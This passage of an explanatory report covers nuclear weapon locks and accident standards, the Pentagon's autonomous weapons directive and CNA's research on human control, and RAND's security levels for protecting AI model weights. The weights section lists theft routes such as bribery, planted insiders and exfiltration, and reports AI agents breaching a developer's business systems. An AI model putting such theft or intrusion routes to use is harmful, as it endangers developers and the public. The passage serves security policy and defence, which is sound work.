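2. meeting the legal and political requirements for American control
3. preventing American or allied troops from using weapons without authority in a crisis or a battle
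4. making a weapon useless to a group or government that had seized it

Wiesner thought existing procedures had at least partly achieved the first aim, and that the fourth would require weapons that destroyed themselves when someone tampered with them. He offered five programs. The smallest covered only the Jupiters and the allied aircraft on quick alert and would take until June 1963. The largest covered every American nuclear weapon committed to NATO in Europe, including those for American forces and for aircraft on carriers in European waters. It would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

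On June 6, 1962, Kennedy chose the largest program in National Security Action Memorandum 160 and ordered urgent research on more advanced locks.

### Resistance and the slow spread of the locks

The order went further than the congressmen wanted. At a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that September, Holifield complained that officials planned to put locks on weapons aboard American ships, where no ally could reach them. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed. He feared that an attack would destroy a headquarters or cut its communications, leaving American troops "disarmed, in effect," with weapons they could not unlock.

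Wiesner had anticipated this objection. Commanders could keep the codes at any level, and in an emergency they could give them to the American officer guarding the weapon. This made the locks acceptable but weakened them, because once the officer had the code, the lock could stop an intruder but not the officer. The protection therefore depended on who held the codes, which NSAM 160 did not settle.

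Some of the first hardware was also makeshift. Sandia could not easily fit the coded switch to certain bombs, so technicians would temporarily cover a socket with a mechanical combination lock. The plan included no device for the Davy Crockett, a small battlefield weapon that troops might carry close to the front.

The White House gave the program the highest national priority in March 1963, according to the list of records in the *Document Library* of the research website The President and the Bomb. The locks spread slowly beyond Europe. *Permissive link for Minuteman* (US Department of Defense, 1963) records that in August 1963 the Pentagon put off a decision on locks for the Minuteman until it had a feasibility report. Stevens describes extreme resentment among military officers when the first locks arrived. In 1968 officials refused Marvin Gustavson, a Livermore physicist, clearance to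 visit NATO bases, and said openly that this was because he kept arguing for more advanced controls.

Several people have a claim to the idea. Stevens thinks Iklé's lock inside the warhead was perhaps the first conception of a PAL. Iklé visited Sandia in this period, and Gustavson's research at Livermore drew partly on his work. But Wilkes invented the switch, Agnew connected it to the problem of allied bases, and the congressmen took it to the president. Neither Kennedy's order nor Wiesner's memorandum mentions RAND. The evidence supports crediting RAND with defining the problem of unauthorized use early and clearly, but does not show that the locks would have come later without RM-2251.

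Iklé's influence is easier to see in Defense Department Directive 5030.15 of June 1960, which required "positive measures" to prevent anyone from deliberately arming, launching or releasing a weapon without orders. Stevens links this standard directly to Iklé's report. The standard applied to every American nuclear weapon, whereas NSAM 160 covered only those in the European theater.

### One-point safety

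Iklé's title also covered accidents, for which officials eventually set numerical safety requirements. In an implosion weapon, chemical explosives surround the nuclear material and must go off on all sides at almost the same instant to squeeze it evenly. A bullet, a fire or a fall would probably set them off at one place. The explosion would scatter plutonium, but the uneven squeeze should not start a significant chain reaction.

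A weapon that behaves this way is called one-point safe. By 1963 the rules required that such an accident release no more nuclear energy than four pounds of high explosive would. The laboratories checked this with calculations and nuclear tests. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for making the weapons, canceled one missile warhead, the XW-35, because of its bad results in a 1957 test series.

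In 1967 officials discovered that they and the designers interpreted the rule differently. Most people understood it to allow a nuclear yield in one case in a million. But the stated odds were about one in 1,000 for an explosion starting at one particular point. The one-in-a-million figure came from multiplying those odds by the chance that an accident would set off the explosive at exactly that point, which was put at another one in 1,000. Stevens regards this as a basic weakness of such calculations, since an error in either guess carries into the answer. If the second chance were really one in 100, for instance, the result would be one in 100,000.

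A Pentagon letter of April 3, 1968, required that if a weapon's explosive went off at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT not exceed one in a million. Designers now had to meet the standard at the worst point.

### The 1968 limits on accidental detonation

A weapon can also detonate because its electrical system malfunctions and fires all the explosives properly. In the 1950s the Army and Sandia tried to work out how much of this risk the country should accept. According to *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, by the Stanford engineer Hellman, they assumed it was acceptable for accidental detonations to kill about as many Americans a year, on average, as hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes did. If such disasters killed 200 people in an average year and a detonation would kill 40,000, the rule would accept one detonation every 200 years.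 Hellman does not endorse this reasoning, and it is hard to see why the public should accept a risk created by the government because natural disasters pose one of the same size.

By the 1960s, a typical requirement limited the chance of a premature detonation to one in a million, without specifying whether this meant per weapon, per year or per accident. Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the Pentagon with the Atomic Energy Commission, saw the political danger, because a chance of one in a million for each of 10,000 weapons comes to about one in 100 for the whole stockpile. Sandia's engineers told him they had meant one in a million for each weapon involved in an accident.

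Walske issued new standards on March 14, 1968. For warheads, they set three limits on the chance of a premature detonation caused by malfunctioning components:

- one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime, in normal storage and operations
- one in a million each time a weapon goes through an abnormal event such as a crash or a fire
- one in 10,000 after launch but before the warhead receives its final arming signal

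Under the first limit, 10,000 weapons would have a combined chance of about one in 100,000 over their lifetimes, which Walske thought the public would probably accept. Once accidents happen, the second limit matters more. Three bomber crashes, at Goldsboro in North Carolina in 1961, Palomares in Spain in 1966 and Thule in Greenland in 1968, involved ten bombs. If each bomb had just met the second limit, which was set later, the combined risk from the crashes would have been one in 100,000, the same as for 10,000 weapons stored safely for their entire lives.

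The limit of one in a million was Sandia's existing design goal, and Walske worked back to the limit of one in a billion from a total he considered politically tolerable, so neither was based on measurement.

No laboratory could check such odds directly. Showing with 95 percent confidence that something fails less than once in a million tries takes about three million tries without a failure. None of the ten bombs in the three crashes produced a nuclear explosion, but at the same confidence level that rules out only failure rates above about one in four.

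Engineers therefore divided the problem among separate devices. If three devices must all fail before a weapon can fire, and each fails once in 100 times, the combined chance is one in a million, and about 300 tests of each device can support the estimate. This works only if the failures are independent. If one crash in 1,000 produces a fire that melts all three devices, the combined chance cannot be lower than one in 1,000.

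Sandia National Laboratories responded with a new design that combined a strong link and a weak link, which its *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* traces to a safety program begun in 1968. A strong link is a rugged switch that keeps electricity away from the detonators until it receives a signal that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* explains that older switches could respond to a stray voltage or a bump from a crew member. A weak link is a part that the weapon needs in order to fire and that fails early in a fire, so the weapon should become unable to fire before the strong link fails. Engineers can burn the two parts together to see which fails first, although they cannot directly observe a one-in-a-million probability.

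The standards also let critics ask whether any given weapon met them. A few years earlier, "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety", an internal paper by Tom Brumleve, a Sandia engineer at Livermore, had compared the small staff working on safety with the much larger one working on reliability. Managers recalled it and filed a single copy. Walske consulted Brumleve on the new limits. Sandia set up a safety department under Stevens and in 1970 began reviewing the older weapons. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a review in the mid-1970s identified four weapon systems that needed "time urgent" attention. Replacing them took much longer, and around 1989 many older weapons still lacked the newer safety features.

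### What the odds left out

Walske's 1968 limits covered malfunctioning components, on the assumption that nobody sent the weapon a signal it was not supposed to get. The three weapons laboratories had sorted the hazards into four groups in Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), and Walske's limits apply to only two of them.

| Hazard | Main safeguards | Limit before launch, 1968 |
|---|---|---|
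| Equipment fails on its own | Several separate signals needed to fire | One in a billion per weapon lifetime |
| A crash, fire or shock makes equipment fail | Parts that block the signal or go dead | One in a million per weapon per accident |
| People make mistakes | Sensors, seals, a rule that nobody works alone | None |
| People act deliberately without orders | Coded locks, guards, a rule that nobody works alone | None |

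The laboratories had described human behavior as "presently the least understood major factor bearing on nuclear safety" and considered spontaneous equipment failure extremely unlikely by comparison. Officials thus set their strictest number for equipment failure, the danger that worried the engineers least and was easiest to calculate. They had a sound reason to leave out human acts, since nobody could defend a figure for them. But a reader who saw only "one in a billion" might think it described the whole risk.

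The Goldsboro accident shows how several failures can combine. A B-52 broke up in the air and two bombs fell out. According to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, a fact sheet from the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns to take missiles off high alert, five of the six safety devices on one bomb failed. A declassified Sandia report found that the impact had moved a switch on the other bomb from "safe" to "armed". The crash had pulled the bombs out of the aircraft and started their normal sequence, as an attack would. Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made the bombs respond better, but the Air Force had not yet installed the kits. Stevens knew of no procedure for checking whether safety changes reached the weapons promptly.

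Odds for a single weapon also leave out the effects weapons can have on each other. In 1960, Los Alamos found that when bombs of some designs were carried close together, a one-point explosion in one could affect its neighbors in a way that raised concern about a nuclear detonation. The laboratories called this the popcorn problem.

Operations could also undo a safe design. The B61-5 bomb was the first with Sandia's new safety hardware, but the aging F-4 fighters that carried it for NATO could not send the strong link its special signal in flight. The Air Force chose to bypass the strong link when crews loaded the bomb, so aircraft stood on alert without one of the weapon's two main protections against accidental detonation. In 2007 airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber. The warheads' components worked as designed throughout, but for 36 hours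 nobody in the Air Force knew the missiles were missing.

The political scientist Scott Sagan studied such combinations in his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Some scholars of organizations held that careful management and backup systems can prevent serious accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that complicated systems with closely linked parts will sometimes fail in ways nobody planned for. Sagan found that the nuclear record fitted Perrow's view better than he had expected.

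One of his cases comes from the last day of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. Radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading for Florida. They were running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon. Other radars that should have checked the report were not operating, and the office that normally warned of passing satellites had been given other work because of the crisis. Each fault was minor. The alarm ended when no explosion occurred at the expected time.

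Sagan also argued that safety measures can create new dangers. The Air Force kept a B-52 circling over Thule so that it could confirm whether the radar station there had been attacked. The bomber that crashed in 1968 was on that mission. If one of its bombs had detonated near the station, commanders in the United States might have taken the explosion and the loss of contact for the start of a Soviet attack. The chance of that mistake depended on how people would interpret the lost contact, which the standards for weapon components could not address.

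No American nuclear weapon has ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion, and in most recorded incidents only one or two of many safeguards failed. This record is good evidence that the safeguards work, but weaker evidence of how close they came to failing together, because it contains few examples of rare combinations of failures.

In December 1975, as head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Iklé told a National Security Council meeting that launching missiles on warning of an attack was "accident prone" and dangerous. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger implied that officials could ensure no missile was launched without the president's authority. That would have prevented unauthorized launches, but a president who believed a false warning could still have ordered a launch.

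## Human control over weapons: CNA's account and the Pentagon's wording

The coded locks on nuclear weapons let officials control who could use one, but a person who activates a weapon that finds its own targets may not know exactly what it will attack. The Pentagon issued its policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. Both versions require designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

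Officials wrote this phrase before CNA studied the subject. Paul Scharre led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 version, and he later annotated the revision in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023). According to *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US paper for arms talks in Geneva, the working group considered how the military already used autonomy, what it had learned and what it might use in future. In 2018 CNA added evidence from recent wars about when human judgment prevents mistakes and when it fails.

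### What the directive requires

The rules depend on who chooses the target. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human help. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. One formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not, so a missile fired at one formation is semi-autonomous, while a missile that searches an area for any tank of that model is autonomous. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can step in and stop an attack.

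An autonomous weapon normally goes through five stages:

1. Designers must give operators controls they can understand. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask for instructions.
2. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the design. They check, among other things, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.
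3. The military tests the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts.
4. Before units receive it, a second review covers training, test results and legality. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official. The reviewers also check that programmers can quickly correct any unintended behavior.
5. Once the weapon is in use, the military watches for changes that call for more testing. A substantially different algorithm, mission, environment or set of targets requires new approvals.

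Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the two senior reviews, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews for an urgent military need, but not the basic requirement to allow human judgment. The directive does not apply to mines or cyber operations. It also doesn't bind the CIA, as the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out.

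None of this requires a "human in the loop", which usually means a person who approves each attack. A commander might send out a weapon to destroy any enemy armored vehicle in a ten-kilometer square of desert for the next hour, choosing the place, time and kind of target but never seeing the vehicles. A rule requiring a human in the loop would forbid this, but the directive could allow it if the senior officials found the commander's judgment sufficient for those conditions.

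Some participants in the Geneva talks, which take place under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons, prefer a third phrase, "meaningful human control". *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) is a primer on the phrase, and Cook's *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the Air Force's Air University, recommends making such control a requirement. Some supporters of the phrase think a person must make the final decision to fire, while others would accept control at earlier stages, so "meaningful" is hardly more precise than "appropriate".

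The 2023 revision did not change the central phrase. A defense official called it "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). Breaking Defense reported that the text grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a new working group, but no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clear up the ambiguity.

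### What Lewis found on the battlefield

Larry Lewis, the director of CNA's Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence, had spent a decade analyzing military operations. According to Just Security's contributor profile, *Larry Lewis*, he was the lead analyst on a study of civilian casualties that supported Generals David Petraeus and Stanley McChrystal. He drew on that work in *Redefining Human Control*, which CNA published in March 2018. He wrote it for the Geneva talks under a Navy contract, but the opinions were his own.

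Lewis thought the delegates relied too heavily on the person who pulls the trigger. About half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan came from misidentification, in which someone deliberately fired at civilians they had mistaken for fighters.

In May 2011, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar Province saw four people who seemed to be digging on a nearby ridge. The enemy had attacked the post every day for a week. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to be carrying a weapon. The commander approved an attack. The people on the ridge were children cutting grass with sickles and using their headscarves to carry it. One girl died and four other children were wounded.

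A strike in Uruzgan in February 2010 went wrong even though the Americans had hours to think. A Predator drone followed a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. Analysts watching the video told the drone's crew that children were present, but that information never reached the ground troops who had to decide whether to strike. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties.

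Lewis's third example began with a machine's mistake. In April 2003 a Patriot air defense battery in Iraq classified an American Navy jet as a ballistic missile. The operator ordered the launchers into their operating mode without checking the track, and seconds later the system fired automatically and killed the pilot. Lewis identified several earlier points at which people could have prevented the death. For example, planners could have set up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and the crew of a radar plane that had correctly identified the jet could have worked with the battery to build a shared picture of the sky.

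In the period Lewis studied in Afghanistan, drones caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of manned aircraft, even though a person controls every drone strike and drones carry good cameras and precise weapons. He blamed a complicated chain of command and poor information sharing. He also thought the drones' reputation for precision had made forces complacent, so they adopted inadequate procedures.

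Moving decisions earlier seemed to help. Starting in 2009, McChrystal's command in Afghanistan had planners consider the risk to civilians in advance, study normal daily life in an area, and place snipers so that troops would need bombs less. Civilian casualties fell over time, with no apparent harm to the missions or increase in friendly casualties.

This is strong evidence that a person at the trigger is not enough, but it doesn't show that the person is unnecessary. Lewis chose cases in which people failed, and nobody had counted the times a soldier looked again and held fire. Even in Uruzgan, the helicopter pilots stopped shooting when they noticed bright clothing of the kind Afghan women wear. Lewis concluded that human judgment "remains essential".

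### Which of CNA's ideas reached policy

Lewis recommended that the Geneva talks focus on preventing mistaken attacks rather than on human control as such. Lewis also recommended that governments spread control across the whole process of choosing and attacking targets, try autonomous weapons first where there are few civilians, such as under water, and compare how often autonomous and ordinary weapons hit the wrong target. In CNA's announcement of the report, Lewis called the usual view of human control "too narrow".

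Several of these ideas have counterparts in official texts.

| Lewis's recommendation in 2018 | Closest official text |
|---|---|
| Exercise control throughout planning and targeting | The 2023 directive requires room for judgment in "planning and employment processes" |
| Begin in easier settings | The directive exempts some supervised defensive systems from senior review |
| Develop new tests for systems that change | The directive requires monitoring, and more testing after changes |
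| Learn from mistakes in use | A 2026 Senate committee bill would create a repository of incidents |
| Compare error rates with those of ordinary weapons | The directive has no such requirement |

These matches are weak evidence of influence. Lewis mentioned the defensive exemption as existing American policy, and he cited the 2012 directive as an example for other countries. That directive already aimed to minimize "unintended engagements", so his main proposal was that the Geneva talks adopt a goal the Pentagon already had. Others also argued for a wider view of control, including the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018).

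CNA had a more direct route into the Navy. The Chief of Naval Operations ordered an AI framework for the Navy Department, and *An AI Framework for the Department of the Navy* (Lewis and Vavrichek, 2019) describes how CNA wrote a draft from an outline by the Navy's writing team. The next month CNA released *AI Safety* (Lewis, 2019), a safety plan sponsored by the Chief of Naval Operations' staff. Lewis argued that the Pentagon had taken concrete steps on the ethics of AI but not on its safety. He worried about civilian casualties, friendly fire and accidental escalation, which call for technical and operational experts rather than ethicists.

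The plan separated the general risks of AI, such as bias, unpredictable behavior and tampering, from risks specific to particular missions. Lewis wanted the Navy to put someone in charge of AI safety, run regular experiments with people and machines working together, and use the results to set requirements. Operators also needed the right amount of trust in the technology, since too much leads them to accept its errors and too little leads them to ignore it.

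CNA analysts later collected 565 possible risks from hundreds of documents for and against autonomous weapons. They grouped the risks into 13 categories and phrased each one as a question that buyers and commanders could use as a checklist. A checklist is easier for an official to apply than an argument about the nature of control. But outside analysts cannot join the Pentagon working group that reviews particular weapons, because the directive limits membership to government employees and serving military personnel.

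### The case for a vague phrase

The right amount of human involvement varies with the weapon. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a supersonic missile flying just above the waves, and a person who had to approve each shot might be too slow. Few civilians are likely to be hit in that situation. A weapon that chose its own human targets in a crowded city would need far closer supervision. A single rule strict enough for the city could keep the ship from defending itself in time.

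Technology also changes faster than directives do. *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war*, a 2018 commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warned that this is a problem for any rule based on current technology.

These are good reasons not to specify one level of control for every weapon, but weaker reasons for leaving the standard entirely to the Pentagon. The Pentagon decides what "appropriate" means each time, and the directive doesn't require it to publish its reasons, so outsiders have little way of telling whether it has broken its own rule. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can even agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

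### Congress tries to define it

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense authorization bill that would put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify in more detail what it requires. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, interrupt it and take manual control. The weapon would also have to record the data and logic it used to select targets.

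The directive treats the ability to interrupt an attack as a feature of some autonomous weapons, but the bill would require it. The committee also wanted the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and it assigned much of the checking to the department's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version of the bill in July over the war in Iran, and the House passed its own by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's text in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

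In June, President Trump ordered the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal Pentagon memo set deadlines for organizing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

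### A person in the nuclear decision

Officials have used firmer words about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using them. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's bill would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

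The 2024 statement and the Senate bill are narrower than the 2022 promise, because they cover the decision but not the information behind it. Suppose an AI system wrongly reports that missiles will land in twelve minutes, and the president believes it and orders a launch. The launch would violate neither text, because a person made the decision. The Patriot operator was also present, and he acted on a machine's mistaken classification. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, but the committee left it out.

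The narrow rule is still useful because it forbids a machine from launching on its own after a false alarm, and two rival governments can agree to it without revealing how their warning systems work. Lewis's broader idea of control would add questions about the process, such as how many independent sensors must confirm an attack, how much time the president has, and whether anyone involved knows enough to doubt the computer.

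## Security levels for AI model weights

RAND's analysts supplied much of the vocabulary for discussing the theft of AI models, whereas the Pentagon had settled on its phrase about human judgment before CNA studied the subject. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, May 2024) proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the kind of attacker a developer could expect to keep out. Developers and officials have since borrowed the labels and the protective measures, though often only one of the two.

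### What a thief gains

A frontier model is expensive to train but cheap to run. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that models process, so a thief could generate a million words for under $7. Sella Nevo, lead author of the RAND report, said in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that a thief probably saves much more than the training cost, which leaves out talent and infrastructure.

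A thief can also run the model without the developer's safeguards. A capable model might then help its user carry out cyberattacks or make a biological weapon, so governments as well as developers have an interest in keeping the weights secure. The incentive to steal them grows with the model's abilities. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026 because of its skill at hacking. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* noted that the company's weights had become a more attractive target.

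RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to protect than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can memorize a model's design, and much of the training data is public. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, and most people who work with them never need to read the whole file. RAND left out models with published weights, since guarding one copy of a public file doesn't keep the weights secret.

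### Attackers, routes and levels

RAND's analysts sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time, money and infrastructure behind them, and listed 38 ways of getting at the weights. Some are ordinary, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into giving up a password. Others include bribery, planting a spy as a job candidate, picking up signals that computers leak, and armed break-ins. One method needs only a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device.

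On a scale of 1 to 5, experts scored how likely each class of attacker was to succeed by each route. Defenses against a route went into SL2 if the route scored 1 for amateurs but more than 1 for professional hackers. Eight routes scored 1 for everyone except state-level attackers, so a company that plans only for criminals may overlook them. The team then adjusted the lists of defenses in further discussions with the experts. The budgets and team sizes below come from RAND's definitions of the attackers.

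| Level | Attack it should withstand | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication; a log of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers; security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; an insider threat program; two independent layers of security |
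| SL4 | About 100 specialists backed by a state, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; vetting of investors; four independent layers |
| SL5 | About 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights stored on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND's wording gets more cautious toward the top. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most of its attackers, but one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet possible and expected that reaching it would take help from national security agencies.

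The experts' scores describe a single attempt, but RAND estimated that the leading countries could mount more than 100 SL4-type operations in a year. If a company has a 95 percent chance of stopping each such attack and a rival government makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 percent.

### Who supplied the evidence and the money

These scores rest largely on judgment, because successful espionage is rarely made public. RAND interviewed 32 experts according to its methods chapter, or 31 according to its conclusion. Of the 32, 14 worked at frontier AI companies and six were government security specialists. Most commented on fewer than half of the attack routes. RAND combined their answers into what it called a "center of mass" rather than a true average. It overruled experts who called an attack infeasible when attackers of that class had already carried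 it out.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about whether defining the highest levels made sense. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. A table listing only the five levels does not show this disagreement.

Gifts from "RAND supporters" paid for the work, according to its funding statement, so no federal agency had commissioned it or had to approve it. Some of the people best placed to use the levels had still contributed to them. RAND thanked Anne Neuberger, then a White House cybersecurity official, and Jason Clinton, who ran security at Anthropic, for their insights.

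### From a description to a label

A developer meets a security level if it can stop a certain attacker. The listed measures are an estimate of the minimum needed to do so. A company could complete the whole SL3 list, leave a spare copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, and lose it to a hacker working alone. RAND warned about such copies and wrote that its lists were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". RAND's newsletter *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024) described the report less carefully as a "first-of-its-kind playbook".

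RAND and the AI companies influenced each other. In safety frameworks published in 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised stronger protection for more dangerous models, and some companies had already described the attackers they expected to face. RAND found that these frameworks lacked concrete security measures and offered its levels as a rough blueprint. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework adopted RAND's scale by name. It recommended security roughly in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, and higher levels for models that could automate AI research.

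RAND's SL3 and Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard have similar names but cover different threats. SL3 covers insiders, such as a senior member of the research team. ASL-3, which Anthropic first applied in May 2025, excluded sophisticated insiders. Treating the two as equivalent would mean overestimating Anthropic's commitment on insider threats, the danger that RAND's experts most agreed about.

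Outsiders also have little way to check a company's level. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker could only give a personal estimate of the industry's level because nobody had stated it publicly. The speaker added that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which falls short of SL2. Another RAND report, on enforcing AI security standards, compared the rules for nuclear, chemical and health care organizations. It concluded that effective regimes need capable institutions, clear requirements, and ways to verify compliance and punish failure. Of these, the 2024 security levels supply at most the requirements.

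The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) goes furthest in turning the scale into a standard. Developed with frontier laboratories, government partners and security experts, it expresses the top level as additions to SP 800-53, the federal government's main catalog of security controls. It defines SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart top-priority operations" by the most capable institutions. This sets a stronger requirement than RAND's definition, which includes the qualifiers "be claimed to" and "most." The change may be only an effort to write more plainly, but an auditor would look for different things under each definition.

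### The export rule

In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put several similar measures into a regulation, the *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), which set conditions for exporting advanced AI chips and controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. According to the rule's preamble, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), officials feared that such models would help people without expertise make weapons of mass destruction and would support powerful cyberattacks.

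Companies could store controlled weights outside a listed group of friendly countries only in data centers that met the rule's security requirements. Many of these requirements correspond to items in RAND's lists.

| Export rule | Nearest RAND measure | RAND's level |
|---|---|---|
| Keep weights on devices that no other organization uses | Dedicated devices for weights | SL3 |
| Run a program to detect and manage insider threats | Insider threat program | SL3 |
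| Allow only a narrow, reviewed interface where data could leave quickly | Interfaces that make copying harder | SL3 |
| Monitor and limit how fast each interface sends out data | Hardware-enforced limits on output | SL4 |
| Meet requirements consistent with FedRAMP High, a federal standard for cloud services | Compliance with FedRAMP High | SL4 |

The security terms mention neither RAND nor its levels. FedRAMP High and insider threat programs were common before 2024, so their presence in both documents is weak evidence of RAND's influence. The limits on output are better evidence, because few ordinary security rules are based on how long it would take to steal a file. The rule made these limits mandatory, although RAND had reported "heated debate" about them, with some experts calling them incredibly useful and others calling them ineffective and harmful to legitimate users.

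BIS required the narrow interface wherever "the model weights may be extracted in six months or less". Extracting a one-terabyte file in six months requires a rate of about 63 kilobytes per second. A chatbot serving 10,000 people at once, at 200 bytes of text per second each, sends 2 megabytes per second, enough to move the same file in six days. Any popular service would therefore have needed the narrow interface.

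The BIS rule told each operator to assess "the capabilities, intentions, and opportunity of an adversary" for itself, instead of using the attacker categories RAND had defined. RAND had warned against this because organizations that choose their own threats can reach wildly different conclusions about what counts as secure. BIS did set common minimum requirements, but a company that met them could not tell which attackers it was supposed to stop.

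Nobody had to comply with the security terms, which were due to take effect on January 15, 2026. In May 2025, BIS told its enforcement officers not to enforce the rule. It also said it would formally rescind and replace the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

### When AI agents do the hacking

RAND defines its attacker classes on the assumption that money, skill and staff increase together. In these classes, an attacker with $1,000 is an amateur, and one with $10 million has a hundred specialists. AI systems that can hack on their own weaken that assumption.

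In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents got in through third-party software. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said the agents had not reached any model weights (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk.

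The security levels concern the weights, so the intrusion is not a failure of the levels. Separating the weights from ordinary office systems is meant to limit the damage from this kind of break-in. Office systems still matter, though, because RAND's list of attack routes includes bribery and extortion, and a spy who knows what employees earn has a better idea of whom to approach. The list also includes attacks through suppliers. The 12 hours exclude the time Cathedral's staff spent building the agents.

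Once the agents exist, though, their builders can use them against another company much more cheaply. RAND had made a similar point about states, which develop a hacking capability once and use it in many operations. If small groups can do the same, an operation's budget is a less reliable guide to its danger. Thieves could also use a stolen model to do some of the hacking for the next theft.

RAND's method still works when attackers' capabilities change, but its published scores have to be updated. The team wrote that the scores described "current feasibility" and that some might change substantially. Suppose AI lets a lone hacker find unknown software flaws that only a state could find in 2024. Under RAND's rule, the defenses against those flaws would move from SL4 down to SL2. A company that met SL2 in 2024 would no longer meet it unless it had those defenses. Anyone who quotes a level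 should therefore say when experts last scored the attacks behind it.

Some security measures depend less on the attacker's skill. RAND took a similar approach to protecting bomber bases in 1954, preferring measures that would still work if the enemy grew stronger than expected. If hardware allows only 10 kilobytes per second to leave a machine, copying a one-terabyte model from it takes more than three years, regardless of the intruder's skill. But a company selling access to its model has to let out far more data than this limit allows.

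### Copying a model from its answers

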